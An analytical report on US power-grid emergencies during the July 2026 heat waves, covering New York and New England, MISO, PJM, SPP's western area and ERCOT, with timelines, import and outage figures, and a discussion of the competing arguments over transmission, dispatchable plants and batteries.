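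Even with the new line, net imports from Quebec were nearly 14 gigawatt-hours (GWh) lower than in the June 2025 heat wave, according to Grid Status. Most of the drop was on an older connection, over which New York exported power in the mornings and imported it in the evenings.

NYISO made up for the missing supply partly with demand response. It called on customers statewide from 4 to 10 p.m. on 1 July and from 3 to 10 p.m. on 2 and 3 July, then only downstate from 3 to 10 p.m. on 4 July. Those calls covered 27 hours over four days, so the grid was under strain for longer than the one-day Energy Watch. NYISO also called on out-of-state plants that it pays to be available. Meanwhile, some gas pipelines and local gas companies issued operational flow orders, which typically require customers, including power plants, to keep their gas use close to what they have scheduled.

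Prices indicated that power was scarcest in New York City and on Long Island. They rose above $1,000 per MWh there for some intervals on 2 July, then fell below $200 by early afternoon, according to S&P Global's *Extreme US heat wave boosts power prices, demand* (2026). The next evening, thunderstorms further restricted the flow of power into the city, because NYISO lowers the limits on lines into the city when storms threaten, in case lightning disables one. Grid Status found that these lower limits helped push prices downstate more than $6,000 per MWh above those upstate.

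### Reserves shared with PJM

When a grid loses a large plant or line, its neighbors can each send a little power for a few minutes while it brings up its own reserves. PJM logged five such events with NYISO during the heat wave.

| Time (Eastern) | Loss recorded by PJM | Reserves shared (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July, 9:41–10:13 p.m. | "Boline 1", 524 MW | 71 |
| 2 July, 9:45–10:15 p.m. | Oswego, 816 MW | 136 |
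| 2 July, 11:51 p.m. – 3 July, 12:21 a.m. | Bruce, 900 MW | 133 |
| 3 July, 6:32–6:50 p.m. | Several imports and generators | 100 |
| 4 July, 8:05–8:20 a.m. | Astoria DC tie line, 1,200 MW | 183 |

PJM apparently provided the help each time, since the plants and lines it named are outside its territory. Oswego is in upstate New York, and Bruce is a nuclear plant in Ontario. "Boline" is probably a misspelling of Bowline, a plant on the Hudson. PJM covered between 13% and 17% of each loss whose size it recorded.

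Sharing reserves doesn't by itself indicate an emergency. *System & Market Operations Report* (George, 2026) lists three similar activations among northeastern grids in June, for losses of 750 to 1,050 MW. But the activation on the evening of 3 July came while PJM was at EEA 2.

The largest loss, on 4 July, was almost certainly the second failure of the Champlain Hudson line. The line ends at Astoria, in Queens, and NYISO recorded its failure three minutes before PJM began sharing reserves. The timing was fortunate, because load is low at 8 a.m. on a holiday Saturday. The timing of the Oswego plant's failure was also fortunate, because it came well after the evening peak. The plant's 816 MW was almost twice the margin NYISO had expected for the summer, so the same failure three hours earlier would have been much harder to absorb.

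New York was still supplying PJM through ordinary power sales on 2 July, the day New York's reserves fell low enough for an alert. PJM was importing about 700 MW from New York in the early afternoon, close to the scheduled amount, according to S&P Global.

### Governor Hochul's appeal

NYISO suggested on 1 July that people raise their thermostats and put off using major appliances. Governor Kathy Hochul made a broader appeal the next day, which *Gov. Hochul asks New Yorkers to conserve electricity during prolonged heat wave* (Thrasher, 2026) reported at 1:49 p.m.

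Hochul asked New Yorkers to set air conditioners between 75 and 78°F and avoid unnecessary appliance use, if they could do so safely. She cited higher demand and "unexpected load challenges", but did not say what these challenges were. She added that large consumers that could switch to other fuels had already done so. The request was voluntary, in line with an Energy Watch. How much it reduced load is unknown, because Markham's estimate of demand response covers only the programs run by NYISO and the utilities.

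### Why Con Edison cut off 9,800 customers

On 3 July, Consolidated Edison (Con Edison), New York City's utility, deliberately shut off power to about 9,800 homes and businesses in the Southwest Queens neighborhoods of Howard Beach, Ozone Park, Richmond Hill and South Ozone Park. Con Edison (2026) blamed equipment problems caused by extreme heat and heavy demand, and said it had cut service to speed up repairs and prevent longer, more widespread outages.

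By this account, Con Edison was protecting its local network, not responding to a supply shortage. NYISO's actions support that explanation. In a statewide shortage, NYISO would have ordered load shedding, which utilities usually rotate among customers for up to an hour at a time. It would normally do so only in an Energy Emergency, and by 3 July it had already ended its Energy Watch. Con Edison instead disconnected one group of neighborhoods where its equipment was having problems.

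High demand still contributed by heating the local cables further. Con Edison reduced voltage by 8% to try to limit the damage elsewhere. On 2 July, ABC7 New York's *ConEd reduces voltage in parts of Bronx, Westchester* (2026) reported that the utility had also asked customers in parts of the northeast Bronx and several Westchester suburbs to conserve while crews repaired equipment. By the next morning, the reductions also covered part of northern Brooklyn, according to ABC7 New York's *Voltage reductions remain as Con Ed makes some progress on power outages* (2026).

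The city also had outages beyond the Queens shutoff. On 3 July, News 12 (2026) reported that Con Edison had restored power to 31,000 customers across the city since the heat wave began and was still working to reconnect 5,000 on Staten Island, 5,000 in the Bronx and 6,000 in Queens. These figures suggest that roughly 47,000 customers had lost power at some point, though some may have lost it more than once.

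Two members of Congress from Queens, Gregory Meeks and Grace Meng, later asked Con Edison to credit the bills of people who had lost power. In their letter, published in *Meeks and Meng Demand Con Edison Compensate Queens Families* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2026), they accepted that heat and heavy demand had caused the equipment problems but argued that residents should not bear the cost.

### New England's tight evening

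At 9 a.m. on 2 July, ISO New England warned of "exceptionally tight operating conditions" for that evening. It expected to meet demand and its reserve requirement, but with little surplus if anything went wrong. It planned to have every available generator and demand response resource running by late afternoon, and asked people to use less power between 4 and 8 p.m. This came close to the conditions for EEA 1, except that ISO New England still expected to keep its full reserves.

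Imports were the main uncertainty because New York and Quebec were also hot. Buyers had priced in the risk. Day-ahead prices for the peak hours of 2 July averaged $424.64 per MWh at the Massachusetts trading hub, according to S&P Global, more than eight times New England's average day-ahead price in June.

The evening passed without an emergency, partly because demand peaked about 500 MW below forecast. ISO New England's *New England power system prepared for summer heat* had projected a peak of 25,228 MW in normal weather. The actual peak was slightly above that and 1,122 MW below the hot-weather projection.

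Imports from Quebec also held up overall. Grid Status found that about 27 GWh more flowed into New England during 72 hours of this heat wave than during a 72-hour period in June 2025, an average increase of 375 MW. A new line into Maine, New England Clean Energy Connect, accounted for all of the increase, while flows on the two older lines fell. Some of the added power was harder to use because the new line ends about 130 miles from Boston and transmission south from Maine was congested.

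Wind also helped, with output 78% higher than in the June 2025 heat wave and never below 400 MW. As a result, New England burned less oil, about 42,000 MWh compared with 67,000 MWh, although load was also slightly lower.

ISO New England had issued the same kind of alert three weeks earlier, on 11 June, when load reached only 21,145 MW. George wrote that several generators failed that day and the load forecast rose, and by noon the operator projected no surplus for the evening. The Abnormal Conditions Alert lasted ten hours. Such an alert therefore indicates a thin supply margin, which can occur without very high demand. ISO New England's *Grid remains reliable as June heat wave brings highest peak* (2025) describes a more serious event, an actual capacity deficiency on 24 June 2025, when load reached 26,024 MW, about 670 MW more than on 2 July 2026.

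### The return to normal

Falling demand eased the pressure on both grids. New York's peak dropped to 30,032 MW on 3 July, when many businesses were closed, and to 26,576 MW on 4 July. ISO New England expected its peak to fall by about 1,000 MW on 3 July. It lifted its alert that night, declaring conditions normal, and forecast cooler weather from 5 July.

New York's equipment took longer to recover than its reserves. NYISO still needed demand response downstate on 4 July, probably because the Champlain Hudson line had failed that morning. In Southwest Queens, Con Edison was still running parts of its network at reduced voltage at 7:45 a.m. on 5 July, according to Notify NYC's *Con Edison Energy Conservation Request* (2026). Some of the downstate plant and line outages were continuing when Markham presented the review on 16 July. On 21 July, a NYISO daily capacity report (2026) still listed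 the Champlain Hudson line's import limit as zero.

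## The mid-July heat wave in MISO and PJM

A second heat wave spread across the Midwest and mid-Atlantic in the week of 13 July. MISO went to EEA 2 on 15 July, even though its load was about 1 GW lower than two weeks earlier. PJM stayed at EEA 1 and sent MISO a steady supply of about 6 GW, whereas it had cut exports to MISO during the first heat wave.

### MISO's load on 30 June

MISO's load reached 121 GW at 5 p.m. on 30 June, two days before the heat peaked on the East Coast. E&E News, using federal data that go back to 2016, called this the highest level in at least a decade. That is less certain because RTO Insider's *Late August Heat Wave Delivers 122-GW MISO Summer Peak* gave a slightly higher figure for 2024, and MISO put its 2025 summer peak at 121 GW. Rounding, or the difference between an hourly average and a momentary peak, could explain these small differences. All three peaks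 were well below MISO's record of 127 GW, set in 2011.

The load on 30 June does not seem to have caused an emergency. E&E News described the alerts in New York and New England that week and local outages in Michigan and Wisconsin, but mentioned no alert from MISO. If MISO issued a warning that day, it was probably at one of the lower levels.

In May, MISO's *Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (IURC) Summer Reliability Forum* (2026) forecast below-normal to near-normal summer temperatures in MISO's North and Central regions, where the July emergency occurred, and above-average heat in the South. A seasonal average can still include a very hot week, so the forecast was of little use for judging the risk on any particular day.

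### 15 July: from Step 1 to Step 2

MISO's load climbed above 117 GW early in the week and peaked at about 120 GW, according to *Heat Event Prompts Emergency Alerts* (2026) by the market analysis firm Energy GPS. On the morning of Wednesday, 15 July, MISO announced a Maximum Generation Event Step 1 (EEA 1) for its North and Central regions, which run from the Dakotas and Minnesota to Michigan and Indiana, and south to Missouri and part of Kentucky. The event did not cover MISO's South region, which includes Louisiana and Mississippi.

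NMPP Energy's *[MISO] Updated* (2026), an alert relayed to municipal utilities, listed MISO's three reasons: forced outages at power plants, above-normal temperatures, and higher load than forecast. MISO did not say how much generation had failed or how far load had exceeded the forecast. It did not mention data centers, although it expects their demand to grow quickly.

A year earlier, on 23 June 2025, MISO declared Step 1 for much the same area. NMPP Energy's *MISO* (2025) listed the reasons as heat, high load and "transfer capabilities", meaning limits on how much power the lines could bring in. In 2026, MISO cited plant failures instead of transfer limits.

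The table lists the main events of 15 July on both grids in Central Daylight Time. This is the same as Eastern Standard Time, which MISO uses in its notices all year.

| Central time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02 a.m. | PJM warns its members to prepare for voltage problems under heavy load |
| 10:15 a.m. | NMPP Energy relays MISO's Step 1 notice |
| 2 p.m. | MISO's Step 1 event is due to start |
| 3:25 p.m. | PJM issues an EEA 1 alert for the next day |
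| 3:57 p.m. | A Missouri television station reports that MISO has declared EEA 2 |
| 4 p.m. | MISO's EEA 2 period begins |
| 4–5 p.m. | PJM's load peaks |
| 8 p.m. | MISO's EEA 2 period is due to end |
| 8:25–8:30 p.m. | MISO's net imports reach their highest level |
| 11 p.m. | MISO's Step 1 event is due to end |

The evidence that MISO reached Step 2 comes from organizations that received its alerts, not from a published MISO notice. The most precise account is a press release from the city of Columbia, Missouri, reported by Shiner, which described an EEA 2 covering the Central and North regions from 4 to 8 p.m. Energy GPS also reported that MISO moved from Step 1 to Step 2 in the middle of that week.

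A third account, Minnesota Rural Electric Association's *Minnesota co-ops encourage conservation as MISO issues grid alert* (2026), also fits. It too is dated 15 July, and it relayed MISO's request that consumers across the Midwest save electricity. The co-ops suggested raising thermostats by a few degrees and leaving appliances and unneeded lights off until later that night. Under MISO's procedures, such public appeals belong to Step 2. MISO's August presentation to Missouri regulators describes the procedure but does not list the July declarations.

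Together, these accounts leave little doubt that MISO reached Step 2 on 15 July. The exact end time of each step is less clear, because 8 p.m. and 11 p.m. were planned times that MISO could have changed. NMPP Energy marked the event as resolved at 8:58 a.m. on 16 July, but that is probably when its staff closed the notice.

Step 2 was unusual, but MISO had already reached it earlier in 2026. MISO's *Missouri Public Service Commission Update* (2026) lists two Step 2 events on 24 January, during Winter Storm Fern. MISO blamed forecasting errors, unavailable power plants and low wind output for its difficulties in that storm. All three also contributed in July.

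### Why the evening was the tight period

Buyers had expected high prices in the evening. Energy GPS reported day-ahead prices of $800 to $900 per MWh for the evening peak hour, and real-time prices were even higher during the afternoon and evening.

Solar output was strong for most of 15 July. Goggin (2026), in *MISO Shows Value of Interregional Transmission with Record Imports during Heat Wave*, put it at around 16 GW when MISO's load peaked and noted that the high-pressure systems behind heat domes usually bring clear skies. But wind output was weak throughout the heat wave, at times averaging less than 4 GW in the critical evening hours, so there was little wind to replace solar after sunset.

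Energy GPS put net load above 109 GW on the tightest day, probably 15 July. The subtraction below shows how net load could rise that high after total load had begun to fall.

| (GW) | At the load peak | One evening hour |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 120 | 117 |
| Minus solar | 16 | 4 |
| Minus wind | 4 | 4 |
| Net load | 100 | 109 |

The evening load and solar figures are illustrative, chosen to match the reported net load. The table uses 4 GW of wind for both hours. In this example, customers use 3 GW less in the evening than at the peak, but solar output drops by 12 GW, so the remaining power plants, batteries and imports have to provide 9 GW more.

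A power plant that failed at noon could therefore matter more at 7 p.m. This also explains how MISO could have an emergency on 15 July with slightly less load than on 30 June. The two days probably differed in how much supply was available in the evening and how well MISO had anticipated the need for it.

### Record imports after sunset

MISO filled much of the evening gap with power from its neighbors. Goggin found that net imports averaged 17,149 MW in the hour from 8 to 9 p.m. Central time and reached 17,873 MW for five minutes within that hour. The hourly figure beat MISO's previous record, set during the January 2019 polar vortex, by more than 4,300 MW.

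If net load was still near 109 GW at that point, imports covered almost one-sixth of it. Imports followed net load through the day and rose as solar output faded. They peaked just after the planned end of EEA 2, so MISO still depended heavily on its neighbors when it was due to stop asking customers to cut back. By then the sun had set in most of the region, and load would normally have been falling as the evening cooled.

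Hanson reported that PJM exported a consistent 6 GW to MISO during the second heat wave. If that rate held during the record hour, PJM supplied about 35% of MISO's net imports, and MISO's other neighbors supplied the remaining 11 GW or so.

PJM's load peaked between 5 and 6 p.m. Eastern time on 15 July, while MISO's record import hour ran from 9 to 10 p.m. This gap helped because PJM's demand had been falling for about four hours by the time MISO needed imports most.

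### PJM's second round of alerts

PJM issued a Hot Weather Alert on Saturday, 11 July, for 14 to 17 July. At noon on 14 July it issued low-voltage alerts for the following two days, and that afternoon it declared EEA 1 for 15 July. It declared EEA 1 again for 16 July.

The alerts were similar to those of early July, but PJM took fewer emergency actions. It recorded no calls for demand response and no EEA 2. On 15 and 16 July, it only warned its members that it might repeat its order of 2 and 3 July to change voltage settings to cope with heavy load.

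Temperatures were also lower. Dajewski's second review of the month, *July Hot Weather Operations* (2026), gave a high of 93°F for PJM's average temperature weighted by electricity use, compared with 97°F on 2 July. Philadelphia reached 97°F, five degrees below its earlier high, and Chicago 96°F. Humidity still pushed Philadelphia's heat index, which estimates how hot the air feels, to 109°F.

PJM's preliminary peak on 15 July was 159,021 MW, and PJM paid no one to cut back that day. The peak was about 9,100 MW below the unrestricted peak estimated for 2 July, PJM's record day, but only about 3,000 MW below the load PJM probably served in that hour with demand response in use.

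Transmission was still a problem, though less so than earlier in July. McLaughlin (2026), in *Largest US electric grid ramps up warnings amid hot temperatures*, reported that congestion, including around northern Virginia, helped push spot prices from about $30 per MWh earlier on 15 July to above $300 around noon. The next day, PJM used transmission loading relief from 11:38 a.m. to 10 p.m. But Dajewski counted only 19 local load relief warnings in the whole second heat wave, compared with 28 on 2 July alone.

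### Wildfire smoke cut both solar output and load

Smoke from fires in Minnesota and Canada drifted south across PJM's territory from 15 to 17 July. Smoke blocks some sunlight, so solar panels produce less power. It also keeps the air and buildings cooler, so air conditioners use less. Operators have to forecast both the drop in solar output and the drop in demand.

Dajewski reported that temperatures were 2 to 7°F below the day-ahead forecast, largely because of thick smoke. He listed the effect on load and solar forecasts among the week's main challenges. PJM's load forecasts had been accurate until the hotter days, when the smoke arrived.

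McLaughlin reported that PJM expected load to reach 164.1 GW at about 6 p.m. on 15 July, roughly 5 GW more than the actual peak. Smoke probably doesn't explain the whole error, because it was still spreading that day and parts of the mid-Atlantic reached the upper 90s. Dajewski showed the lost solar output only in a chart, so the two effects are hard to compare precisely.

A rough comparison suggests that the smoke made the evening of 15 July easier for PJM. Goggin put PJM's solar output at over 11 GW during the record hour on 2 July. If smoke caused most of the 5 GW drop in load, it would have had to remove nearly half of that 11 GW to cancel out the benefit. Hanson described both effects but did not estimate which was larger.

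The result could differ in another place or at another time of day, because smoke can reduce solar output at noon, when it is highest, but not after sunset. MISO's solar output was still about 16,000 MW when load peaked on 15 July, so the smoke does not seem to have caused the shortage there.

### Why PJM could export this time

PJM had less demand to meet and somewhat more generation available than on 2 July.

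| (MW) | 2 July | Mid-July |
|---|---|---|
| Peak before demand response | 168,158 | 159,021 |
| Generation out | 18,363 | 15,248–17,707 |
| Expected demand response | 6,113 | None called |
| Highest alert level | EEA 2 | EEA 1 |

The mid-July outage figures are Dajewski's range for 14 to 17 July. Outages were still above the seasonal average of 12,800 MW, so PJM's power plants had only partly recovered. Most of the improvement came from lower demand.

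Lower demand and fewer outages gave PJM roughly 9.8 to 12.3 GW more spare capacity than on 2 July. About 6.1 GW of that replaced the demand response used on 2 July, assuming customers delivered the expected reductions that day. That left about 3.7 to 6.1 GW, and the top of this range is close to what PJM sent to MISO. The comparison leaves out changes in wind, solar, reserves and other power trades, but it suggests that PJM had enough capacity for the exports without having a large surplus.

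The lower-than-expected load also helped. If load had reached the forecast 164.1 GW, PJM would have needed about 5 GW more at the peak, almost as much as it was exporting to MISO. PJM might then have had to call on demand response or cut exports, as it had at the start of July.

Location probably mattered too. PJM's worst transmission limits were on lines carrying power east toward Washington and northern Virginia, but its border with MISO is in the Midwest, so plants in western PJM could send power to MISO without using those lines. That would not have been enough on 2 and 3 July, when PJM was short of generation throughout its region.

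Some of PJM's supply depended on the federal order of 14 July, which let certain plants exceed their permit limits. Dajewski reported that 23 generating units, with about 5.47 GW of capacity, ran above those limits for a total of 692 hours. Fewer units exceeded the limits than in early July, but they had more capacity and averaged about 30 hours each, up from nearly 12. They may not all have exceeded their limits at the same time, but without the order, PJM might have had much less power to send to MISO.

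### The argument over transmission and power plants

Goggin works for Grid Strategies, a consulting firm that advocates for more transmission. On 21 July, he argued that lines between regions had been important in keeping air conditioners running, because they let the hardest-hit areas buy surplus power from places with milder weather. He concluded that more of these lines and a varied mix of power sources would be the best protection against extreme weather.

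MISO's record imports support the first part of this argument. Finding another 17 GW within its own region that evening would have been very difficult, especially with some plants out of service. MISO's mention of transfer limits during the June 2025 emergency also suggests that line capacity can be the obstacle.

But a transmission line can deliver only the power that the region at the other end can spare. PJM and MISO were also connected in early July, when PJM cut its exports because it was short of power. Goggin noted that at PJM's record peak on 2 July, MISO was one of four neighbors that together sent PJM about 900 MW. More transmission capacity between PJM and MISO would have done little to create a surplus when both were hot. Longer lines to regions with different weather could help more, though Goggin acknowledged that heat domes usually cover larger areas than extreme cold does.

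Darrick Moe, chief executive of the Minnesota Rural Electric Association, had a different explanation. On the day of the emergency, he warned that retiring reliable plants before adequate replacements were ready could make such alerts more common. He wanted more "dispatchable" plants, which operators can turn up when needed, and an end to Minnesota's ban on new nuclear plants.

The low wind output that evening supports Moe's concern about relying on the weather. But MISO also cited forced outages, and dispatchable plants can fail or lose output in the heat. Goggin found that four nuclear units in the Midwest, two in MISO and two in PJM, were running below full power the next morning, possibly because of limits on their cooling water. MISO did not say which kinds of plants had failed on 15 July, so we can't tell from its notice how much difference more dispatchable capacity would have made.

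Goggin proposed charging batteries with daytime solar power and using them after sunset, the period MISO covered with imports. The batteries would have to store enough energy to last through the evening, because net load can stay high for several hours.

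## The Southwest Power Pool, 20–31 July: the highest alert level

On Monday, 20 July, five days after MISO's emergency, SPP declared EEA 3, the highest alert level, for its western area. It lasted 53 minutes. Neither PJM nor MISO had gone above EEA 2. SPP declared EEA 2 in the same area on 24 July. Its much larger eastern area set a demand record on 27 July without an emergency.

### Two areas under one operator

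Most of the United States gets its power from one of two networks, the Eastern and Western Interconnections. Generators spin in step within each network but not across the two, so power can pass between them only through converter stations, which carry a limited amount. SPP operates in both networks and balances supply and load separately in each, so it has an East area and a West area.

SPP's West area dates from 1 April 2026, when SPP extended its full wholesale market to the West. SPP had already served western utilities for years, and an SPP fact sheet describes an earlier market that balanced supply in real time for more than a dozen participants in eight states. *SPP RTOE Early Market Impacts and Data Access* lists members including Colorado Springs Utilities, the Platte River Power Authority, Tri-State Generation and Transmission, and Basin Electric. Xcel Energy's Colorado utility,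 the largest in the state, did not join and trades with the area across its border.

Losing a power plant is harder to cover in a small area because the plant supplies a larger share of the load. In the East, where load peaked at about 58 GW in July, losing a 250 MW plant would remove supply equal to 0.4% of that peak, compared with 4.3% in an area one-tenth as large. A small area also has fewer plants that can take over, and a single hot spell or lull in the wind is more likely to affect all of it. Imports can make up for this if neighbors have spare power and the lines can carry it.

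Prices on the afternoon of 28 July suggest that the two areas cannot help each other much. According to S&P Global's *SPP sets all-time peakload record of 58.127 GW* (2026), power cost more than $550 per MWh at SPP's North Hub, in the East, and about minus $56 at its West Hub. A negative price means sellers are paying to deliver power, usually because of a local surplus. With large enough links between the areas, that surplus would have flowed east and brought the prices closer together.

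On 20 July the East was only under a resource advisory, which SPP classes as normal operations.

By then, SPP had been balancing the West for less than four months. Platte River's chief power supply officer, Melie Vincent, told its board on 30 April that gas turbines were running much more than before and prices were volatile. Vincent attributed much of this to SPP's operators "trying to figure out the western side", Powell reports in *Gas Turbines Ramp Up As Colorado Joins Regional Grid System*. Nothing in the accounts of 20 July suggests that inexperience contributed to the emergency.

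### 20 July: EEA 3 within half an hour

SPP warned its members the evening before, in a notice carried in NMPP Energy's *SPP Declares Conservative Operations Advisory for the West Balancing Authority (BA) area* (2026), posted at 7:24 p.m. Central time on 19 July.

The fullest timeline of the emergency is in *Board of directors regular meeting* (2026), a packet from Platte River Power Authority, the public utility that supplies Fort Collins and three other communities in northern Colorado.

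| Central time | Mountain time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 a.m. | 10 a.m. | SPP's conservative operations advisory takes effect |
| 3:54 p.m. | 2:54 p.m. | Craig Unit 1, a coal plant in Colorado, fails |
| 4:38 p.m. | 3:38 p.m. | SPP declares EEA 1 |
| 5:07 p.m. | 4:07 p.m. | SPP goes to EEA 3 |
| 6 p.m. | 5 p.m. | SPP steps down to EEA 2 |
| 6:45 p.m. | 5:45 p.m. | SPP steps down to EEA 1 |
| 9:35 p.m. | 8:35 p.m. | SPP ends the emergency |

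Platte River did not label its time zone, but its times must be Mountain time, because it listed the start of the advisory as 10 a.m. and SPP's own notice gave 11 a.m. Central. Read as Mountain time, they agree with Montalbano, who put EEA 1 at 4:38 p.m. Central. Montalbano labeled the later steps as Eastern time, but those times match Platte River's only if they are also Central.

McLaughlin's report that SPP issued the EEA 3 at about 6 p.m. Eastern also fits. When he reported that SPP lowered the alert a couple of hours later, he probably meant its return to EEA 1, since SPP had left EEA 3 within the hour. In all, the West spent 1 hour 38 minutes at EEA 2 or above.

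### The plants that failed

Platte River attributed the emergency to an unexpected generation outage just as the West was nearing its daily peak. It did not name the plant. McLaughlin reported that several plants had tripped offline, and Montalbano cited RTO Insider's report that a 250 MW coal plant had failed as solar output was falling.

Craig Unit 1 may have been one of these plants. It failed because of an air heater problem 44 minutes before SPP declared EEA 1, and Platte River expected it to be out for a month. The unit can produce 446 MW, so it could be the plant in RTO Insider's report if it was running at partial output. Neither Platte River nor Montalbano made that connection.

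SPP had ordered Craig Unit 1 to run from 18 July, but the unit was already out of service when the emergency began. Montalbano's guess that SPP had called on it to fill the gap was therefore wrong. The unit's owners had planned to retire it, but federal emergency orders were keeping it available.

### Reserves, imports and overloaded lines

SPP and its members got through the evening on reserves, imports and lower demand. Platte River called on its demand response customers and asked the public to use less power until 9 p.m.

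Its gas turbines also helped. Staff had spent July testing "wet compression" on two of them, which adds water to the air entering the turbine to recover some of the output lost in hot weather. This gave SPP another 25 MW to use in an emergency. Over the month, the turbines produced 28.3% of their maximum possible output, compared with a budgeted 6.1%, partly because SPP called on them as reserves.

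So much imported power was flowing into the West that several transmission lines exceeded their operating limits, and SPP declared a transmission emergency alongside the energy emergency. More imports would have eased the power shortage but made the overloads worse. SPP relieved the lines by changing which plants were running, and falling demand helped. It returned to normal operations at 9:35 p.m. Central. The Department of Energy's *DOE Order No. 202-26-36* (2026), which would have let SPP use large customers' backup generators, took effect 84 minutes later.

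Platte River reported that SPP never needed to cut off customers. Estes Park, one of the four communities Platte River serves, lost all power for about 15 minutes on 7 July and again on 27 July, but Platte River suspects lightning caused both outages.

### 24 July: a sudden loss of imports

At 1:09 p.m. Central on Friday, 24 July, NMPP Energy posted a notice that SPP was extending its western advisory to 1 August. The notice, *SPP is Extending the Conservative Operations Advisory* (2026), listed uncertain forecasts, high load, plant outages, hot weather and possible low wind and solar output as the reasons.

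That evening the West unexpectedly lost some of its imports. SPP declared EEA 1 at 7:59 p.m. Central and EEA 2 five minutes later. Neighboring regions sent emergency power, and SPP ended the alert at 10:41 p.m. without declaring EEA 3 or cutting off customers. Platte River did not identify the lost imports or explain why they stopped.

This second emergency was less severe, but the West spent an hour longer at EEA 2 or above than on 20 July. The emergency also showed the risk of relying on imports, which had helped SPP recover four days earlier. Colorado Springs Utilities asked its customers to save electricity, citing high demand. The appeal probably reached many of them too late. The local television station's report, *Colorado Springs Utilities asking customers to voluntarily conserve electricity* (Gavato, 2026), went online 25 minutes after the emergency ended.

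Platte River's main coal plant, Rawhide Unit 1, also failed on 23 July and was out from 3 a.m. to 2:20 p.m. Mountain time. It returned before the late afternoon, and SPP did not declare an EEA that day.

SPP extended the conservative operations advisory in the West a few days at a time. The last extension reported by the American Public Power Association ran to the start of 6 August. Energy emergencies were in force for less than eight hours of those 16 days.

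The two emergencies also raised prices. From April through June, the highest day-ahead price Platte River recorded was $82 per MWh. In July it was $1,619, and the real-time price reached $3,642. Platte River's net cost of supplying its communities that month was $8.2 million, which was $2.2 million over budget.

### 27 July: record load in the East

Demand in the East was highest the following Monday. The population-weighted average temperature across SPP was 89°F, the highest since August 2023. S&P Global quoted SPP spokesperson Seth Blomeley as saying that load peaked at 58.127 GW at 4:47 p.m. Central, with no significant problems. SPP had forecast a peak of 58.53 GW.

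Micek had reported a lower peak of 56.553 GW on the day itself, from SPP data for 4:50 p.m. That figure was probably preliminary or left out some of the load. Hourly data from the federal Energy Information Administration support the higher number, with an hourly average of 57.9 GW at 5 p.m. (Mey, 2026, *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record*).

Micek's earlier figure and the 58.127 GW figure both exceed the previous record of 56.184 GW, set on 21 August 2023. S&P Global wrote that the new peak beat that record by 369 MW, but that is the margin for Micek's earlier figure. The 58.127 GW figure gives a margin of 1,943 MW, or 3.5%. The smaller margin could still be the fairer one if SPP measured the 2023 record in the same way as the lower figure.

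New solar farms supplied about as much power as load had grown since 2023, if the two records are comparable:

| (GW) | 21 August 2023 | 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak load | 56.18 | 58.13 |
| Solar output | 0.13 | 2.1 |
| Load minus solar | 56.05 | 56.03 |

At the peak, the East's other power sources therefore had to supply almost exactly as much as they had three years earlier. SPP had a resource advisory in force there from 25 to 30 July but did not raise it to an emergency.

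### The dispute over wind, solar and batteries

Montalbano, writing for the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver, blamed the western emergency on renewable energy. She argued that customers had to put off running their appliances because wind and solar "did not show up to work". She also defended Platte River's plan to build five gas turbines.

Some evidence supports this. In its public appeal on 20 July, Platte River cited low wind and solar production across the West, high temperatures and more plant outages. Its own wind farms produced 23.8% of their maximum that month, compared with a budgeted 28.3%, although a monthly average is weak evidence of output on one afternoon.

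But Montalbano gives too little weight to the plant failure. She quoted "potential low output from wind" as SPP's reason for declaring EEA 1. SPP had used the same words the evening before, in a list of possible problems that also included plant outages. Low wind probably left the West with less spare power, but SPP had seen that coming and could start other plants early. It had no such warning of the outage. A sudden failure also explains the jump from EEA 1 to EEA 3 in 29 minutes better than a gradual drop in wind does.

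Platte River's heavy use of its existing turbines helps the case for building more, since they can start quickly when something else fails. But plants that don't depend on the weather can fail too, as Craig Unit 1 did.

Evergreen Action, a climate advocacy group, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the summer. Its *ICYMI* (2026) promoted an E&E News article that contrasted the struggles of PJM and SPP with how easily Texas met record demand. According to the article, this was because Texas has plenty of solar and batteries, while PJM and SPP do not. Evergreen Action itself mainly criticized PJM, and neither it nor the excerpts it published discussed what had failed in SPP's West.

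More solar alone might not have prevented the emergency of 20 July. SPP went to EEA 3 at 4:07 p.m. Mountain time, more than four hours before sunset in Colorado, so extra panels would probably have helped if skies were clear, but less so if clouds caused the drop in solar output that RTO Insider reported. On 24 July, SPP was at EEA 2 from just after 7 p.m. Mountain time until well after dark, and extra panels would have added little power for most of that time.

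The argument for batteries is stronger, because a charged battery can replace a failed plant or a lost import within seconds. Platte River is building one that can deliver 100 MW for four hours, but does not expect it to enter service until December. Had it been running, it could have covered 40% of the loss of a 250 MW plant for longer than the West spent at EEA 2 or above on either day.

Market prices are consistent with this. Modo Energy's *SPP July 2026* (2026), an analysis of battery revenues, estimated that a battery in the West could have earned up to $21.20 per kilowatt of capacity in July, compared with $9.70 in the southern part of SPP, where most of its batteries are.

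### Little sign of data centers in the West

Neither SPP, in its notices, nor Platte River, in its account, cited data centers as a cause of either emergency. SPP did ask the Department of Energy for permission to use data centers' backup generators, but the request shows only that SPP saw the generators as a possible source of emergency power.

Platte River's figures look much more like the effect of hot weather. Its load reached a record 738 MW on 20 July, only 31 MW above its 2021 record. Its communities used 10.9% more electricity than budgeted in July, but only 0.7% more over the first seven months of the year, because their use before July was about 22 GWh below budget. Data centers run day and night in every season, so an unexpected increase in their demand would normally have shown up in the earlier months too.

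This test is limited because Platte River's budget may already have included some growth from data centers, and the utility serves only part of the West. Wood Mackenzie's *Commodity Market Report* projects that load across SPP's two areas combined will grow by about 3% a year for 15 years, driven by data centers, electrification and large industrial customers. Ruling out data centers as a factor in the July emergencies in the West would require similar figures from the West's other utilities, especially Tri-State and Basin Electric.

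## Texas: record demand without an emergency

Texas had the same combination of extreme heat and growing data center demand as PJM, but ERCOT did not declare an energy emergency. Its load peaked at about 91.1 GW on 22 July, 6.5% above the previous record, while wholesale prices stayed low. Twelve days later, Governor Greg Abbott halted new data center connections because of the demand they could add.

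ERCOT could not have imported power on the scale that MISO did on 15 July, because most of Texas is on its own grid, with only small links to the Eastern Interconnection and Mexico.

### ERCOT's notices from June to August

In its July overview, ERCOT (2026) lists only two notices, neither about a shortage. The first, on 4 July, concerned a geomagnetic storm, which can disturb power lines. ERCOT issued the second, a "Watch" on 9 July, only because a study of which plants to start had not finished on time. For June, ERCOT (2026) lists only delays in posting market information.

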